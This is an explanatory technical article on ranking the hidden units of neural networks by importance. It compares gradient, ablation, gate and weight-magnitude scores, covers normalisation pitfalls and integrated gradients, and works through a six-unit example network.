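# Ranking the hidden units of a neural network by importance: gradient, ablation and noise methods compared

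## What a ranking of hidden units measures

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or text, into an output by passing numbers through a series of layers. The layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers, and the computing elements in them are called hidden units. After training, researchers can rank these units by importance. They disturb each unit and measure how much the output changes. The disturbance can be infinitesimal (a gradient), total (ablation, which disables the unit) or random (noise). These methods can produce different rankings. Some of the disagreement comes from how each method makes its estimate, but much of it arises because researchers often use "importance" to mean different quantities.

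### Layers, units and scores

A hidden unit computes a single number, called its activation. It multiplies each output of the layer below by a weight, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and applies a nonlinear function to the sum. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(x) = max(x, 0), which leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The weights stay fixed after training, but the activation changes from input to input.

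Convolutional networks, a standard design for images, slide small sets of weights across the whole picture. Each set produces a grid of activations, one per location, called a channel or feature map. Researchers usually count a channel as one hidden unit because the same weights produce the whole grid. In language models, the hidden units are mostly the neurons of the MLP (multilayer perceptron) blocks, which are ordinary hidden layers that process the text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Even a small model such as Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, which solves mathematics problems, has 28 layers with 8,960 of these neurons each. *Scalpel and Brush* (Koltcov, Ignatenko and colleagues, 2026) computed importance scores for all 250,880.

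The last layer produces one number for each class the network can choose, and this number is the class's logit. The softmax function then turns the logits z into probabilities p that add up to 1:

p(c) = exp(z(c)) / Σ exp(z(k)), with the sum running over all classes k.

A network that classifies handwritten digits has ten logits. The Qwen model has 151,936, one for every token in its vocabulary. Choosing the next token is also classification, but with far more classes.

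The gradient is the rate at which an output changes when one number inside the network changes very slightly and everything else that feeds into the output stays fixed. A gradient of 3 with respect to a unit's activation means that raising the activation by 0.01 raises the output by about 0.03. Backpropagation, which most training uses, computes the gradients of one output with respect to every activation in a single backward pass, so gradients take little compute. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes a well-known application, Grad-CAM, which averages the gradient of a class score over all locations in a channel to get one importance weight per channel.

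### The effect of a perturbation

Let S be the class score, meaning whatever single number one has decided to watch. The effect of perturbing unit i on input x is

effect = S(x) in the intact network − S(x) with unit i perturbed.

A positive effect means that the unit was raising the class score. If the effect is negative, the score rises without the unit, so the unit was lowering it.

The definition leaves four choices open: the score, the inputs, exactly what to do to the unit, and how to combine the separate effects on each input into one number. Until all four are made, "this unit is more important than that one" is neither true nor false.

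Removing a hidden unit can reduce a network's overall accuracy while improving its accuracy on one class. In *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019) trained a network with hidden layers of 20 and 10 units to read handwritten digits, reaching 94.6% accuracy. They then removed units one at a time. Removing unit 3 of the first hidden layer lowered overall accuracy by 25.4 percentage points, compared with 11.6 points for unit 19. But removing unit 3 also raised accuracy on images of the digit 5 by 5.7%, the largest improvement in any class from removing a unit in that layer.

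### Where the scores came from

In *Skeletonization* (1988), Mozer and Smolensky wanted to remove unnecessary units from a network, so they defined a unit's relevance as the network's error without it minus the error with it. They had considered measuring importance by the size of a unit's outgoing weights, but gave several reasons against it. Large weights may cancel one another further up the network, or feed units that are already saturated and cannot respond. A unit with large weights may also have a nearly constant activation, in which case a bias could replace it.

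Measuring relevance directly takes a pass through the whole training set for every unit, so Mozer and Smolensky estimated it instead. They imagined a gate on each unit, a factor equal to 1 in normal operation and 0 when the unit is absent, and used the gradient of the error with respect to this factor to estimate the effect of removing the unit. In one test, four inputs correlated with the right answer at 1.0, 0.6, 0.2 and 0. The trained weights followed these correlations, but the relevance scores were close to zero for every input except the first, which was the only one the network needed.

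A year later, in *Optimal Brain Damage*, Le Cun, Denker and Solla scored individual weights instead of units. At the end of training the error is near a minimum, where its first derivative is about zero, so they used the second derivative h to give each weight u a saliency of hu²/2. On a digit-recognition network with 2,578 adjustable parameters, the sum of the saliencies predicted the rise in error well until about 30% of the parameters had been removed.

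Both groups wanted smaller networks, so they measured error over the whole training set. Both also found that the choice of error measure could spoil the result. Mozer and Smolensky trained a network on a task with one rule, which covered fifteen of the sixteen input patterns, and one exception. One hidden unit came to handle the rule and another the exception. With the usual squared error, the rule unit got a relevance of 0.029 and the exception unit 0.033, so the exception unit wrongly ranked higher. With the absolute error, the values were 1.49 and 0.17. The gradient of a squared error is proportional to the remaining error. Because the network learned the exception last, its error on the fifteen ordinary patterns was already close to zero, and those patterns hardly counted in the total.

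Le Cun and colleagues removed an entire layer from an earlier digit-recognition network. The squared error on the training set rose tenfold, but the network misclassified a smaller share of the test digits.

### Choosing the score

Probabilities have the same problem as Mozer and Smolensky's squared error. The derivative of a class's probability with respect to its own logit is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 0.5, about 0.01 when p is 0.99, and about 0.001 when p is 0.999. Once the probability is close to 1, raising the logit further barely changes it. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, note that a component that adds 2 to a logit may raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

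On a single input with two classes, the probability and the logit difference rank the units in the same order, at least if the scores keep their signs, because the probability is an increasing function of the logit difference. The orders can differ after averaging over inputs, because inputs on which the network is confident add almost nothing to the average probability score, even if a unit strongly affects their logits. Cross-entropy, the loss that most classifiers train on, behaves the same way. It is −log p for the correct class, and its gradient with respect to the correct logit has size 1 − p, which vanishes as p approaches 1. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026), which traces a model's outputs back to its training examples, recommends the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), because its gradient lacks this factor.

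A different problem is that a probability cannot fall below zero, which can hide units that lower it. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to". Earlier work had found two attention heads (components that carry information between tokens) that push against the right answer, "Mary". Zhang and Nanda altered the sentence so that the model no longer gave that answer, then copied in the activation of one head at a time from the original run and measured the change in the answer's probability. That probability averaged only 0.03 in the altered run, so no head could lower it by more than that. One of the two heads scored −0.022 and was missed, because the threshold for calling a head important was −0.027. Both heads were identified when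 the score was the difference between the two names' logits. In another experiment, on factual recall in the larger GPT-2 XL, the choice of score changed which token positions ranked higher. When the prompts were disrupted with random noise, the MLP layers mattered 1.74 times as much at the last token of the subject's name as at its middle tokens if measured by probability, but only 0.77 times as much if measured by logit difference.

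Ranking units by their effect on a single logit can mislead, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. A unit that raises all the logits equally can therefore have a large effect on the chosen logit and none on the probabilities. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, show that two networks with identical outputs can have very different logit gradients for this reason. They conclude that probabilities are generally the better choice, except for methods that suffer from vanishing gradients. A single logit also misses units that help a class only by lowering the logits of other classes. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026), which traces one logit back through a language model, lists suppressive components among the things its method misses.

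Using the difference between two logits as the score answers most of these objections. A boost common to both classes cancels out, suppression of the rival class counts, and the score doesn't saturate. When scores disagree, Heimersheim and Nanda trust this one most, and Zhang and Nanda also recommend it. It can still mislead if the network starts out confident in the wrong answer, because almost any damage will then lower that answer's logit and look like support for the right one. Checking the two logits separately helps catch this.

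Loss and accuracy are broader measures because they combine all the classes. Accuracy is also coarse, since it changes only when a unit's effect turns a right answer wrong or a wrong answer right. Neither property is a problem if the aim is to keep the whole network working, but the measure then has to match what one wants to keep. Koltcov and colleagues had an AI agent remove as many neurons as it could from the Qwen model without lowering its BLEU score, which measures how closely the text of an answer matches a reference. On one type of differential equation, removing 22% of the neurons lowered BLEU only from 0.461 to 0.457, but the share of correct solutions fell from 88% to 72%, so many of the neurons that seemed dispensable had evidently contributed to the mathematics.

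The logit difference is the sensible default for explaining why a network prefers one answer to another, but some measure of overall performance is hard to avoid when shrinking a network.

### From many effects to one number

Suppose removing a unit lowers the score by 3 on half the inputs and raises it by 3 on the other half. The mean effect is zero, the same as for a unit that does nothing, but the mean absolute effect is 3 and the mean squared effect is 9. A signed average is therefore suitable for measuring whether a unit helps on balance, but not for determining whether the network uses it.

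When the score is the training loss, this cancellation is almost guaranteed, because training drives the average gradient towards zero. Molchanov, Mallya and colleagues (2019) encountered it in *Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning* when they scored the filters of image classifiers (a filter is the set of weights that produces one channel). Adding up the averaged gradient terms of all the weights in a large filter and squaring only the total gave a score that had very little to do with the filter's true importance. They defined importance as the squared change in loss when a filter is removed. Some removals lower the loss, and a signed score would rank those filters below ones that do nothing. Squaring matched the measured effects of removal better and gave better accuracy after pruning.

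Absolute and squared averages can also disagree. Suppose one unit has an effect of 1 on every input, and another has an effect of 6 on one input in ten and none elsewhere. The first ranks higher by mean absolute effect (1 against 0.6), but the second ranks higher by mean square (3.6 against 1). The order of operations also matters. One of the scores that Koltcov and colleagues use takes the absolute value after averaging over token positions, so positive and negative values at different positions can still cancel. *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) takes the largest score over the positions of a text, then a weighted sum over texts. Using the largest score favours neurons that matter a lot at a single token.

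A ranking also depends on which units are compared with each other. In the Qwen model, activations grow about tenfold from the early layers to the late ones, so a score that includes activation size will put early neurons at the bottom of a ranking of the whole network. Cutting the lowest 30% would remove 98% of the neurons in the first four layers. Ranking within each layer avoids this, but requires a separate decision about how much to cut from each. In two runs, the agent of Koltcov and colleagues made these decisions differently and removed 37,632 and 31,360 neurons. The two lists had 86 neurons in common, yet both trimmed models solved 84–86% of the equations, compared with 88% before trimming. A low rank in one run is therefore weak evidence that a neuron is useless in general.

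### What people use rankings for

Pruning is still the most obvious use of such a ranking. *Unlocking Structured Pruning for Reasoning Language Models via Attention-Preserving MLP Trimming* (2026) scores each MLP neuron of Qwen3-14B by the average squared size of what it adds to its layer's output, and finds that the top 38.2% of neurons account for 89.4% of the total. This score measures a neuron's contribution to its layer, and a large contribution need not change any class score. The software toolkit *CircuitKIT* (2026) instead ranks components for pruning by their effect on one chosen behaviour, whereas older criteria use the general loss or the size of the weights.

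Other researchers want to find the units behind a behaviour. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, looked for the neurons that make Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta, choose "are" after "The parents" and "is" after "The parent". They measured this choice by the difference between the logits of the two verb forms. About 200 MLP neurons preserved nearly all of that difference when every other MLP neuron was held at its average activation. *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning* (2026) describes the usual method, which is to score all neurons, take the top few and intervene on those to verify that they matter. It lists earlier searches of this kind for neurons tied to social bias, particular languages and cultures.

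A ranking can also be used just to choose which units to test. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) uses a gradient-based score to select a broad list of candidate neurons, then relies on causal tests to judge them. This use requires the least accuracy from a ranking because a false candidate only adds some unnecessary testing, although a neuron left off the list is never tested.

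Some importance scores don't involve a perturbation. *NEAT* (2025) compares baselines including the change in log-probability when a neuron is ablated, the size of its activation, the length of its outgoing weight vector, and the product of the last two. Activation size and weight length may correlate with a unit's effect, but they don't measure it, and Mozer and Smolensky's objections to judging units by their weights still apply.

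### A network with six hidden units

A made-up network small enough to work through by hand helps to show where the methods part company. Six hidden units, A to F, feed one class score:

S = 2A + 10B + 4·min(C, 1) + 3·min(D + E, 1) + F

The function min(x, 1) rises with x until x reaches 1, then stays flat. A network can compute it with a ReLU, since min(x, 1) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x).

| Unit | Its term in S | Activation on the input studied | Mean over the data | Standard deviation over the data |
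|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2A | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 10B | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| C | 4·min(C, 1) | 3 | 0.5 | 1.12 |
| D | 3·min(D + E, 1) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| E | 3·min(D + E, 1) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| F | F | 5 | 5 | 0.01 |

On the input studied, the terms add up to S = 4 + 2 + 4 + 3 + 5 = 18. Across the data, C is 3 on one input in six and 0 on the rest. D and E are independent of each other, and each is 0 or 1 equally often.

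A is an ordinary unit, with a moderate weight and an activation that varies a good deal. B has a very large weight but an activation that is always small. C is usually off, and when it is on, it is far into saturation, where more activation adds nothing. D and E are redundant, since either can supply the whole of their shared term alone. F makes the largest contribution on this input, but it hardly varies, so it works like a bias.

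## Perturbing a unit's weights or its activation

One can perturb a hidden unit by changing its incoming weights or bias, the sum that enters the nonlinear function, the activation itself, or the outgoing weights that carry the activation to the next layer. One can also add a gate to the unit and lower the gate's value. Some of these perturbations are equivalent, so they produce the same ranking. Others differ enough to reorder the units, and in many image classifiers a gate in the wrong place gives a score that barely correlates with importance.

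### When two perturbations are the same

Suppose a unit receives inputs x(j) from the layer below and has weights w(j) and bias b. It computes the sum z = Σ w(j)x(j) + b and outputs the activation a = φ(z), where φ is a nonlinear function. The outgoing weight v(k) connects it to unit k of the next layer.

A hidden unit's activation a reaches each downstream unit k only through the product v(k)·a, where v(k) is the outgoing weight to k. Halving all the outgoing weights therefore has the same effect as halving the activation. A gate g changes the product to v(k)·g·a, so setting g to 0.5 also has the same effect. This holds for any nonlinear function and for a reduction of any size, including removal of the unit.

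Scaling a unit's incoming weights and bias by c multiplies z by c, but it scales the activation by c only if φ(cz) = cφ(z). ReLU meets this condition for any non-negative c. GELU, a smooth function common in language models, doesn't. A sum of 2 gives an activation of 1.95, and halving the sum gives 0.84, not 0.98. With a sigmoid, an S-shaped function used in older networks, zeroing all the incoming weights and the bias fixes the activation at 0.5 instead of silencing the unit. In the Llama and Qwen language models, a neuron's activation is the product of two weighted sums, one of them passed through a smooth function, so cutting all its incoming weights by 1% can cut the activation by about 2%.

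| Perturbation | Same as scaling the activation by c? |
|---|---|
| Set the gate to c | Always |
| Multiply all outgoing weights by c | Always |
| Multiply all incoming weights and the bias by c | With ReLU and similar functions |
| Multiply the incoming weights by c, but not the bias | With ReLU, if the bias is zero |
| Add a constant to the bias | No |
| Add a constant to the activation | No |

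### The gate identity

These equivalences give several ways to compute one gradient. When the gate moves slightly away from 1, the unit's output g·a changes at the rate a, so

∂S/∂g = a · ∂S/∂a, evaluated at g = 1.

The gradient with respect to the gate is the unit's activation times the gradient with respect to that activation. It can be computed without adding a gate to the network, and Mozer and Smolensky treated theirs as a notational convenience.

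The outgoing weights lead to the same number. Raising v(k) changes the sum z(k) in unit k at the rate a, so ∂S/∂v(k) = a · ∂S/∂z(k). Multiplying by v(k) and adding up over all k gives

Σ v(k) · ∂S/∂v(k) = a · Σ v(k) · ∂S/∂z(k) = a · ∂S/∂a,

because the activation reaches the score only through those sums. For the incoming weights and the bias, the same steps give

Σ w(j) · ∂S/∂w(j) + b · ∂S/∂b = z · ∂S/∂z.

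With ReLU, the right-hand side again equals a · ∂S/∂a, because z and a are equal when the unit is on and both sides are zero when it is off. Tanaka, Yamins and colleagues (2020) prove this for every nonlinear function with φ(z) = zφ'(z) in *Pruning neural networks without any data by iteratively conserving synaptic flow*, and confirm it on the hidden units of an image classifier. The sum should run over either the incoming parameters or the outgoing weights, because including both would count the unit twice.

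Unit A in the six-unit network has activation 2 and outgoing weight 2. Cutting its activation by 1%, to 1.98, lowers the score from 18 to 17.96, so the gate gradient is 0.04 / 0.01 = 4. Activation times gradient is also 2 × 2 = 4. The gradient with respect to the outgoing weight is the activation, 2, and multiplying it by the weight gives 4 again. If A gets its activation from a single input of 1, with weight 3 and bias −1, the gradients with respect to the incoming weight and the bias are both 2, and the sum is 3 × 2 + (−1) × 2 = 4. Shrinking only the weight, and not the bias, would give 6.

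The identity affects rankings across layers. In a ReLU network without biases, the weights leaving one layer's units are the weights entering the next layer's, so the gate gradients in every layer have the same total, equal to the score S. The average per unit is therefore S/20 in a layer of 20 units and S/1000 in a layer of 1,000. Tanaka and colleagues show that this is why gradient-based pruning of individual weights in an untrained network removes so much of the largest layer, and at high compression can remove all of it.

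### Where they part

Scaling a unit has no effect on inputs where its activation is zero, whereas adding a constant to the activation changes it on every input. The two methods can also rank units differently. On the input studied, adding 0.1 to the activation raises the score by 0.2 for unit A and by 1 for unit B, so B ranks first. Scaling the unit down by 1% lowers the score by 0.04 for A and by 0.02 for B, so A ranks first. Both calculations are correct, but 0.1 is half of B's activation and twice its standard deviation, so adding it measures the effect of a change that B would rarely make.

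Unit C is a more extreme case. It is silent on five inputs in six, and on those five, adding 0.1 raises the score by 0.4. On the sixth, C is far into saturation, so adding 0.1 does nothing. The average gain is 0.33, all of it from inputs on which C contributes nothing. Removing C, by contrast, lowers the score by 4 points on the sixth input and has no effect on the others.

Changing the bias has an effect between those of scaling and shifting. ReLU passes on a small change while the unit is active and blocks it while the sum is well below zero. If the sum is only just below zero, a slightly larger change can switch the unit on. Changing one incoming weight can also switch the unit on, because the effect on the sum is proportional to that weight's input, not to the unit's activation.

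A unit uses the same weights at every location or token, so a change to them acts at all of them. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, instead holds the parameters fixed and takes gradients with respect to activations, which gives a separate score for each neuron at each token. If a single gate multiplies a whole channel, the gate's gradient is the sum of activation times gradient over all locations. Contributions of opposite sign cancel in this sum, which is appropriate for deciding whether to delete the channel but hides what the channel does at each location.

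The same holds across inputs. The gradient of a weight over a batch of images is already a total or an average, so one can no longer take the absolute value or square for each image, whereas activations have a separate gradient for each. Weights have the advantage that training already computes their gradients, and Molchanov and colleagues note that scores based on activations need more memory.

Sometimes the experimenter wants a lasting change to the weights. Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026), in *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients*, compared a damaged vision-language model with 88 people who had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. They multiplied all the weights aligned with the chosen units by random factors, and preferred this to zeroing activations partly because they could adjust the severity gradually.

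### Gate scores against actual removal

For unit A, the gate gradient exactly predicts the effect of removal, because A's term in the score is a straight line. The prediction is off where the score curves. Molchanov and colleagues tested how accurate it is in real networks, using three image classifiers trained on ImageNet. They set one filter at a time to zero, measured the change in loss on a few thousand images, and compared the resulting ranking with the rankings from scores that take less computation. Their preferred score was the squared gradient at a gate placed just after batch normalisation, which rescales each channel. The table gives the Spearman rank correlations with measured importance across all layers tested.

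| Score | ResNet-101 | VGG11-BN | DenseNet-201 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared gate gradient | 0.965 | 0.999 | 0.932 |
| Weight × gradient, squared for each weight, then summed | 0.874 | 0.983 | 0.817 |
| Weight magnitude of the filter | 0.587 | 0.812 | 0.300 |

The second row sums the same terms as the gate gradient but squares each one first. This breaks the identity, because positive and negative terms within a filter no longer cancel, and the correlation drops in all three networks.

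An older score from the same line of work multiplied the activations of a layer's output by their gradients and then rescaled each layer. It reached a correlation of 0.968 on VGG11-BN but only 0.287 on ResNet-101. The rescaling may have hurt comparisons between layers, but that can't fully explain the low result, because the average correlation within layers was also only 0.586. Scores that multiply activations by gradients can evidently differ in quality.

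This is strong evidence that a first-order score can replace thousands of separate removals, at least when the measure is the loss and filters are removed one at a time. It doesn't extend to removing many filters together. In *OrthoReg*, Lubana, Trivedi and colleagues (2020) added up squared scores of this kind over random groups of 10–40% of the filters in another classifier. In the ordinarily trained network, the correlation between these sums and the measured change fell to near zero as the groups grew. They attribute this to correlations between the filters.

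### How normalisation hides a unit

Batch normalisation takes a channel's values over the current batch of images, subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation. It then multiplies by a learned scale and adds a learned shift. If a channel has the values 2 and 6 on a batch of two images, the mean is 4 and the standard deviation is 2, so the normalised values are −1 and 1. A gate set to 0.5 before the normalisation changes the channel's values to 1 and 3. Their mean is 2 and their standard deviation is 1, so the normalised values are still −1 and 1.

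A gate of 0.01 would make almost no difference either. The distinction between the two images disappears only when the gate gets extremely close to zero, leaving just the learned shift for both. The network may depend heavily on that distinction, yet the gradient at a gate of 1 is zero. Likewise, Tanaka and colleagues show that weight times gradient, summed over everything that enters a batch-normalised unit, is exactly zero.

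Molchanov and colleagues ran into this problem in ResNet-18, a smaller classifier that they trained on the ten-class CIFAR-10 dataset. Each of its blocks has two convolutions with batch normalisation between them. For filters in the first convolution, the score's correlation with measured importance was 0.955 with the gate after that normalisation and 0.275 with the gate before it. The misplaced gate did worse than weight magnitude, which had a correlation of 0.660 for the same filters. For the second convolution, where the gate stayed in the same place, the correlation was 0.811 both times.

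With a second-order correction for curvature, the score still fell from 0.968 to 0.376. This makes sense because the output is flat all along the rescaling, so the higher derivatives are zero as well as the first. With gradients computed separately for each image, the score fell less, from 0.775 to 0.642. Normalisation forces only the total over the batch to be zero, so the individual terms can still be large.

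Normalisation may also help explain why summing weight times gradient over a large filter worked so badly for Molchanov and colleagues. They attributed this to the small average gradients of a trained network, but for a filter that feeds into batch normalisation, the sum would be close to zero at any stage of training.

After training, a network normally runs with a stored mean and standard deviation instead of those of the current batch. Rescaling then does change the output, so Tanaka and colleagues computed their pruning score in this mode. Zeroing a channel before normalisation still doesn't switch it off. With a stored mean of 4 and standard deviation of 2, a zero becomes −2, which is further from zero than either of the normal values in the example.

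Language models mostly use layer normalisation or the simpler RMSNorm, which divide each token's vector by its overall size. Scaling one unit changes its share of that vector, so the division doesn't undo it. *L2 Regularization versus Batch and Weight Normalization* (2017) notes that layer normalisation cancels a rescaling only if the same factor applies to the layer's whole weight matrix. In full transformers even that cancellation is approximate, and *An Isotropy-Preserving Spectral Cap for Muon* (2026) lists biases, residual connections and the last unnormalised layer among the reasons. A gate on a single neuron in a language model therefore mostly avoids the problem in ResNet-18, but the neuron still affects the divisor and, through it, every other value in the vector.

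### Weight magnitude as a proxy

The size of a unit's weights is the easiest score to compute, because it requires no data. Mozer and Smolensky had already objected to it, and the symmetries of modern networks make the objection stronger. For example, Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2020) point out in *Neural Mechanics* that multiplying a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 has no effect on what the network computes. The unit is as important as before, but it moves up a ranking by incoming weights and down a ranking by outgoing weights. This rescaling doesn't change weight times gradient, because the gradient shrinks by the same factor as the weight grows.

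In a batch-normalised channel, the incoming weights can be rescaled without adjusting the outgoing ones. *Norm matters* (2018) shows that only the direction of the channel's incoming weight vector affects later layers, not its length. The correlations of 0.3 to 0.8 that Molchanov and colleagues found for weight magnitude must then come largely from how training sets the lengths. That pattern need not be comparable between layers. In DenseNet-201, the correlation averaged 0.737 within layers and 0.300 across them.

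The size of a unit's outgoing weights can also be a misleading guide to its importance. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) describes neurons in GPT-2 that have large outgoing weights but write almost entirely to directions that the final weight matrix maps close to zero, so they have almost no direct effect on the logits. They still lengthen the residual stream vector, so after normalisation they can shrink the contributions of everything else.

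In *Are the High-Weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?*, Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026) study the question in three image classifiers. They rank individual weights, which they call "weight-level neurons", and one filter can contain thousands of them.

The ablation test zeroed weights one at a time and measured the accuracy. At most about 25% of the tenth of weights that mattered most were also in the tenth with the largest absolute values. That overlap is low, but chance would give 10%, so a weight's size is still somewhat informative about its importance.

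They also sorted the weights into ten groups by size and disturbed one group at a time. An equidistant change adds or subtracts the same constant for every weight in the group, and a proportional change multiplies or divides every weight by the same factor. In ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the largest tenth accounted for 45% of the damage when they added a constant and 79% when they divided. A random tenth accounted for 6% and 3%. (The paper labels these numbers as percentage points of accuracy, but each row of its table adds up to 100 with the random group included, so they must be shares of a total.)

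A proportional change moves the largest weights furthest, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, so the equidistant result is the fairer comparison. Even there, an apparent effect of a weight's size may be an effect of its location. Common initialisation methods give smaller weights to wider layers, so the largest weights may come disproportionately from narrow layers.

In a last experiment, they set a group of weights to zero, kept them there and retrained the rest for 20 epochs (passes through the training data). The networks did not recover from losing the largest tenth of their weights. In the two ResNets, the lasting damage came from losing a narrow band around the top 0.1%, and the networks recovered almost fully from losing other parts of the top tenth. This experiment measures whether the remaining weights can learn to compensate, not how much the trained network relies on the missing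 ones.

The study is good evidence against using the size of a single weight as a measure of its importance. It doesn't show whether units with large weights matter more than units with small ones, because Chen and colleagues never removed a whole unit. Removing a unit removes many weights together, and their effects can add up or cancel. Chen and colleagues also warn that zeroing one weight in a large network changes the accuracy by little more than noise, so the overlap figures are most reliable for the smallest classifier, LeNet-5. The correlations reported by Molchanov and colleagues are much better evidence for whole filters.

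Single weights can still matter enormously in language models. In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) zeroed a set of weights that earlier research had identified in OLMo-1B. The model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose by a factor of 3,663. Zeroing weights chosen by size alone in five other models had no measurable effect. They conclude that super weights depend on patterns of extreme activations, which differ between model families, and so can't be found from the weights alone.

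### Choosing the place

A gate used to rank units by the effect of removing them should go on the unit's output, after the nonlinear function and any batch normalisation of that channel. (With ReLU, a gate just before the function works equally well.) One gate should cover the whole channel or neuron if it will be deleted everywhere, but separate gates are needed if it matters at which location or token the unit acts. Perturbing the weights themselves is better for questions about connections or lasting damage. Adding a constant to the activation shows what the unit would do if it were more active, and the constant should be in proportion to how much the unit normally varies.

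Another useful check is to set the gate to 0.5 and then to 0 for a sample of units. A saturated unit such as C can show no change at 0.5 and a large change at 0 in any network. If nearly every unit shows this pattern, a normalisation step after the gate is probably cancelling the scaling, and the gate should go after that step instead.

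## Gradient scores and how to correct them

If each hidden unit's output has a gate, one backward pass gives a score for every unit. Measuring the same effects directly takes at least one forward pass per unit, and a neuron in a language model may need a separate measurement at each token. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) count 2.7 billion such measurements for one 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model. Gradient scores avoid nearly all of this computation, but they are less accurate because a gradient is accurate only for tiny changes, and removing a unit is a large change.

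### One backward pass

The procedure is the same for image classifiers and language models:

1. Run the network on the input and store every unit's activation. This is the forward pass.
2. Compute the class score S, for example the difference between two logits.
3. Run backpropagation from S instead of from the training loss. This is the backward pass, and it gives the gradient ∂S/∂a for every activation a.
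4. Multiply each gradient by the change in activation whose effect is of interest.
5. For a channel, add up the products over all locations.

In the six-unit network, the backward pass gives a gradient of 2 for A, 10 for B and 1 for F. The gradients of C, D and E are 0 because their terms in the score are at their maximum.

### Three scores from one gradient

Step 4 is easy to skip or to vary, so the name "gradient score" covers at least three quantities. The gradient alone estimates the effect of adding the same small constant to every unit's activation. Gradient times activation estimates the effect of setting the unit to zero, and it equals the gradient at the unit's gate. One can also multiply the gradient by the difference between the activation and a reference value r:

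first-order score = ∂S/∂a · (a − r).

This estimates the effect of replacing a with r. If r is the unit's activation on a contrasting input, such as the same sentence with a different name in it, the method is called attribution patching. Nanda proposed it as a fast substitute for activation patching, which copies in the other activation and runs the network again. Attribution patching takes two forward passes, one for each input, and one backward pass, however many units there are.

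The table gives all three for the six-unit network, using each unit's mean as the reference value. It also shows the effects that two of them estimate.

| Unit | Gradient | Gradient × activation | Effect of setting to zero | Gradient × (activation − mean) | Effect of setting to mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 10 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
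| E | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| F | 1 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

Unit B ranks first by gradient, F by gradient times activation, and A by gradient times the activation's difference from its mean. Both products match the real effects for every unit except C.

The gradient alone does not account for how far each activation can move, as the example of unit B shows. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) compared eight scores for picking the top five neurons in each layer, which were then used to find groups of neurons that explain a prediction. The gradient alone reached 6.31% on the paper's measure of success. Multiplying it by the standardised activation (the activation minus its mean, divided by its standard deviation) raised this to 9.04%.

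### The error of a straight-line estimate

Write s(a) for the class score as a function of one unit's activation, with the input fixed and the later layers free to respond. Replacing a with r changes the activation by δ = r − a. The slope of s also changes along the way: after a distance t it is roughly s′(a) + s″(a)·t. Adding up the slope over the whole distance gives the Taylor expansion

s(a + δ) = s(a) + s′(a)·δ + ½·s″(a)·δ² + R,

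where s″ is the curvature and R is a remainder that arises because the curvature changes too. If it changes by at most L per unit of activation, R is no larger than L·|δ|³/6. The effect of the replacement is s(a) − s(a + δ), so

effect = s′(a)·(a − r) − ½·s″(a)·δ² − R.

The first term on the right is the first-order score. The other two are its error.

Suppose a unit with activation a contributes a² to the score, and a is 3. Its gradient is 6, so gradient times activation predicts that removing the unit will lower the score by 18. The actual drop is 9. The curvature is 2, and subtracting half the curvature times the squared activation, ½ × 2 × 3² = 9, corrects the prediction from 18 to 9.

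The same correction does not reduce the error for unit C. The unit's term in the score is flat at an activation of 3, so the gradient and curvature are both zero there, and the entire error of 4 is in the remainder. The function bends at an activation of 1, which does not affect its derivatives at 3.

### Averaging the gradient along a path

One can find the bend by taking gradients at other activations. The average slope between r and a, multiplied by a − r, is exactly the effect of replacing a with r. For C, the gradient is 4 between 0 and 1, and 0 between 1 and 3. The average is therefore 4/3, and multiplying it by 3 gives 4, the true effect of removing C. In practice one averages over a finite number of points, which adds some error. With ten evenly spaced points from 0.3 to 3, three have a gradient of 4, so the estimate is 3.6.

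This is the idea behind integrated gradients, which was originally designed to score input features such as pixels. When applied to hidden units, it has two versions that can produce different scores. Moving one unit at a time recovers the effect of removing that unit alone. But this takes several forward and backward passes per unit, whereas removing the unit takes one forward pass, so this version is useful mainly as a check on other estimates.

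Moving all the units together takes only a handful of passes in total, but the scores no longer estimate the effect of removing each unit separately. If all six activations rise in proportion from zero, the term shared by D and E reaches its maximum halfway along, and each gets a score of 1.5. Removing either one alone leaves the class score unchanged, while removing both lowers it by 3. The six scores (4, 2, 4, 1.5, 1.5 and 5) add up to 18, the whole class score. This version divides the credit for a prediction among the units, which makes redundant units visible.

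How much averaging the gradients helps depends on the task. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) ranks the attention heads and MLP layers of language models and measures how much of the original behaviour returns as more of the top-ranked components are kept. On four tests of subject-verb agreement, integrated gradients scored 1.10 to 1.27 and a single gradient 1.10 to 1.26. On addition, integrated gradients scored 1.20 and a single gradient 0.14, and there were similarly large gaps on three other arithmetic tasks.

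### Conductance and internal influence

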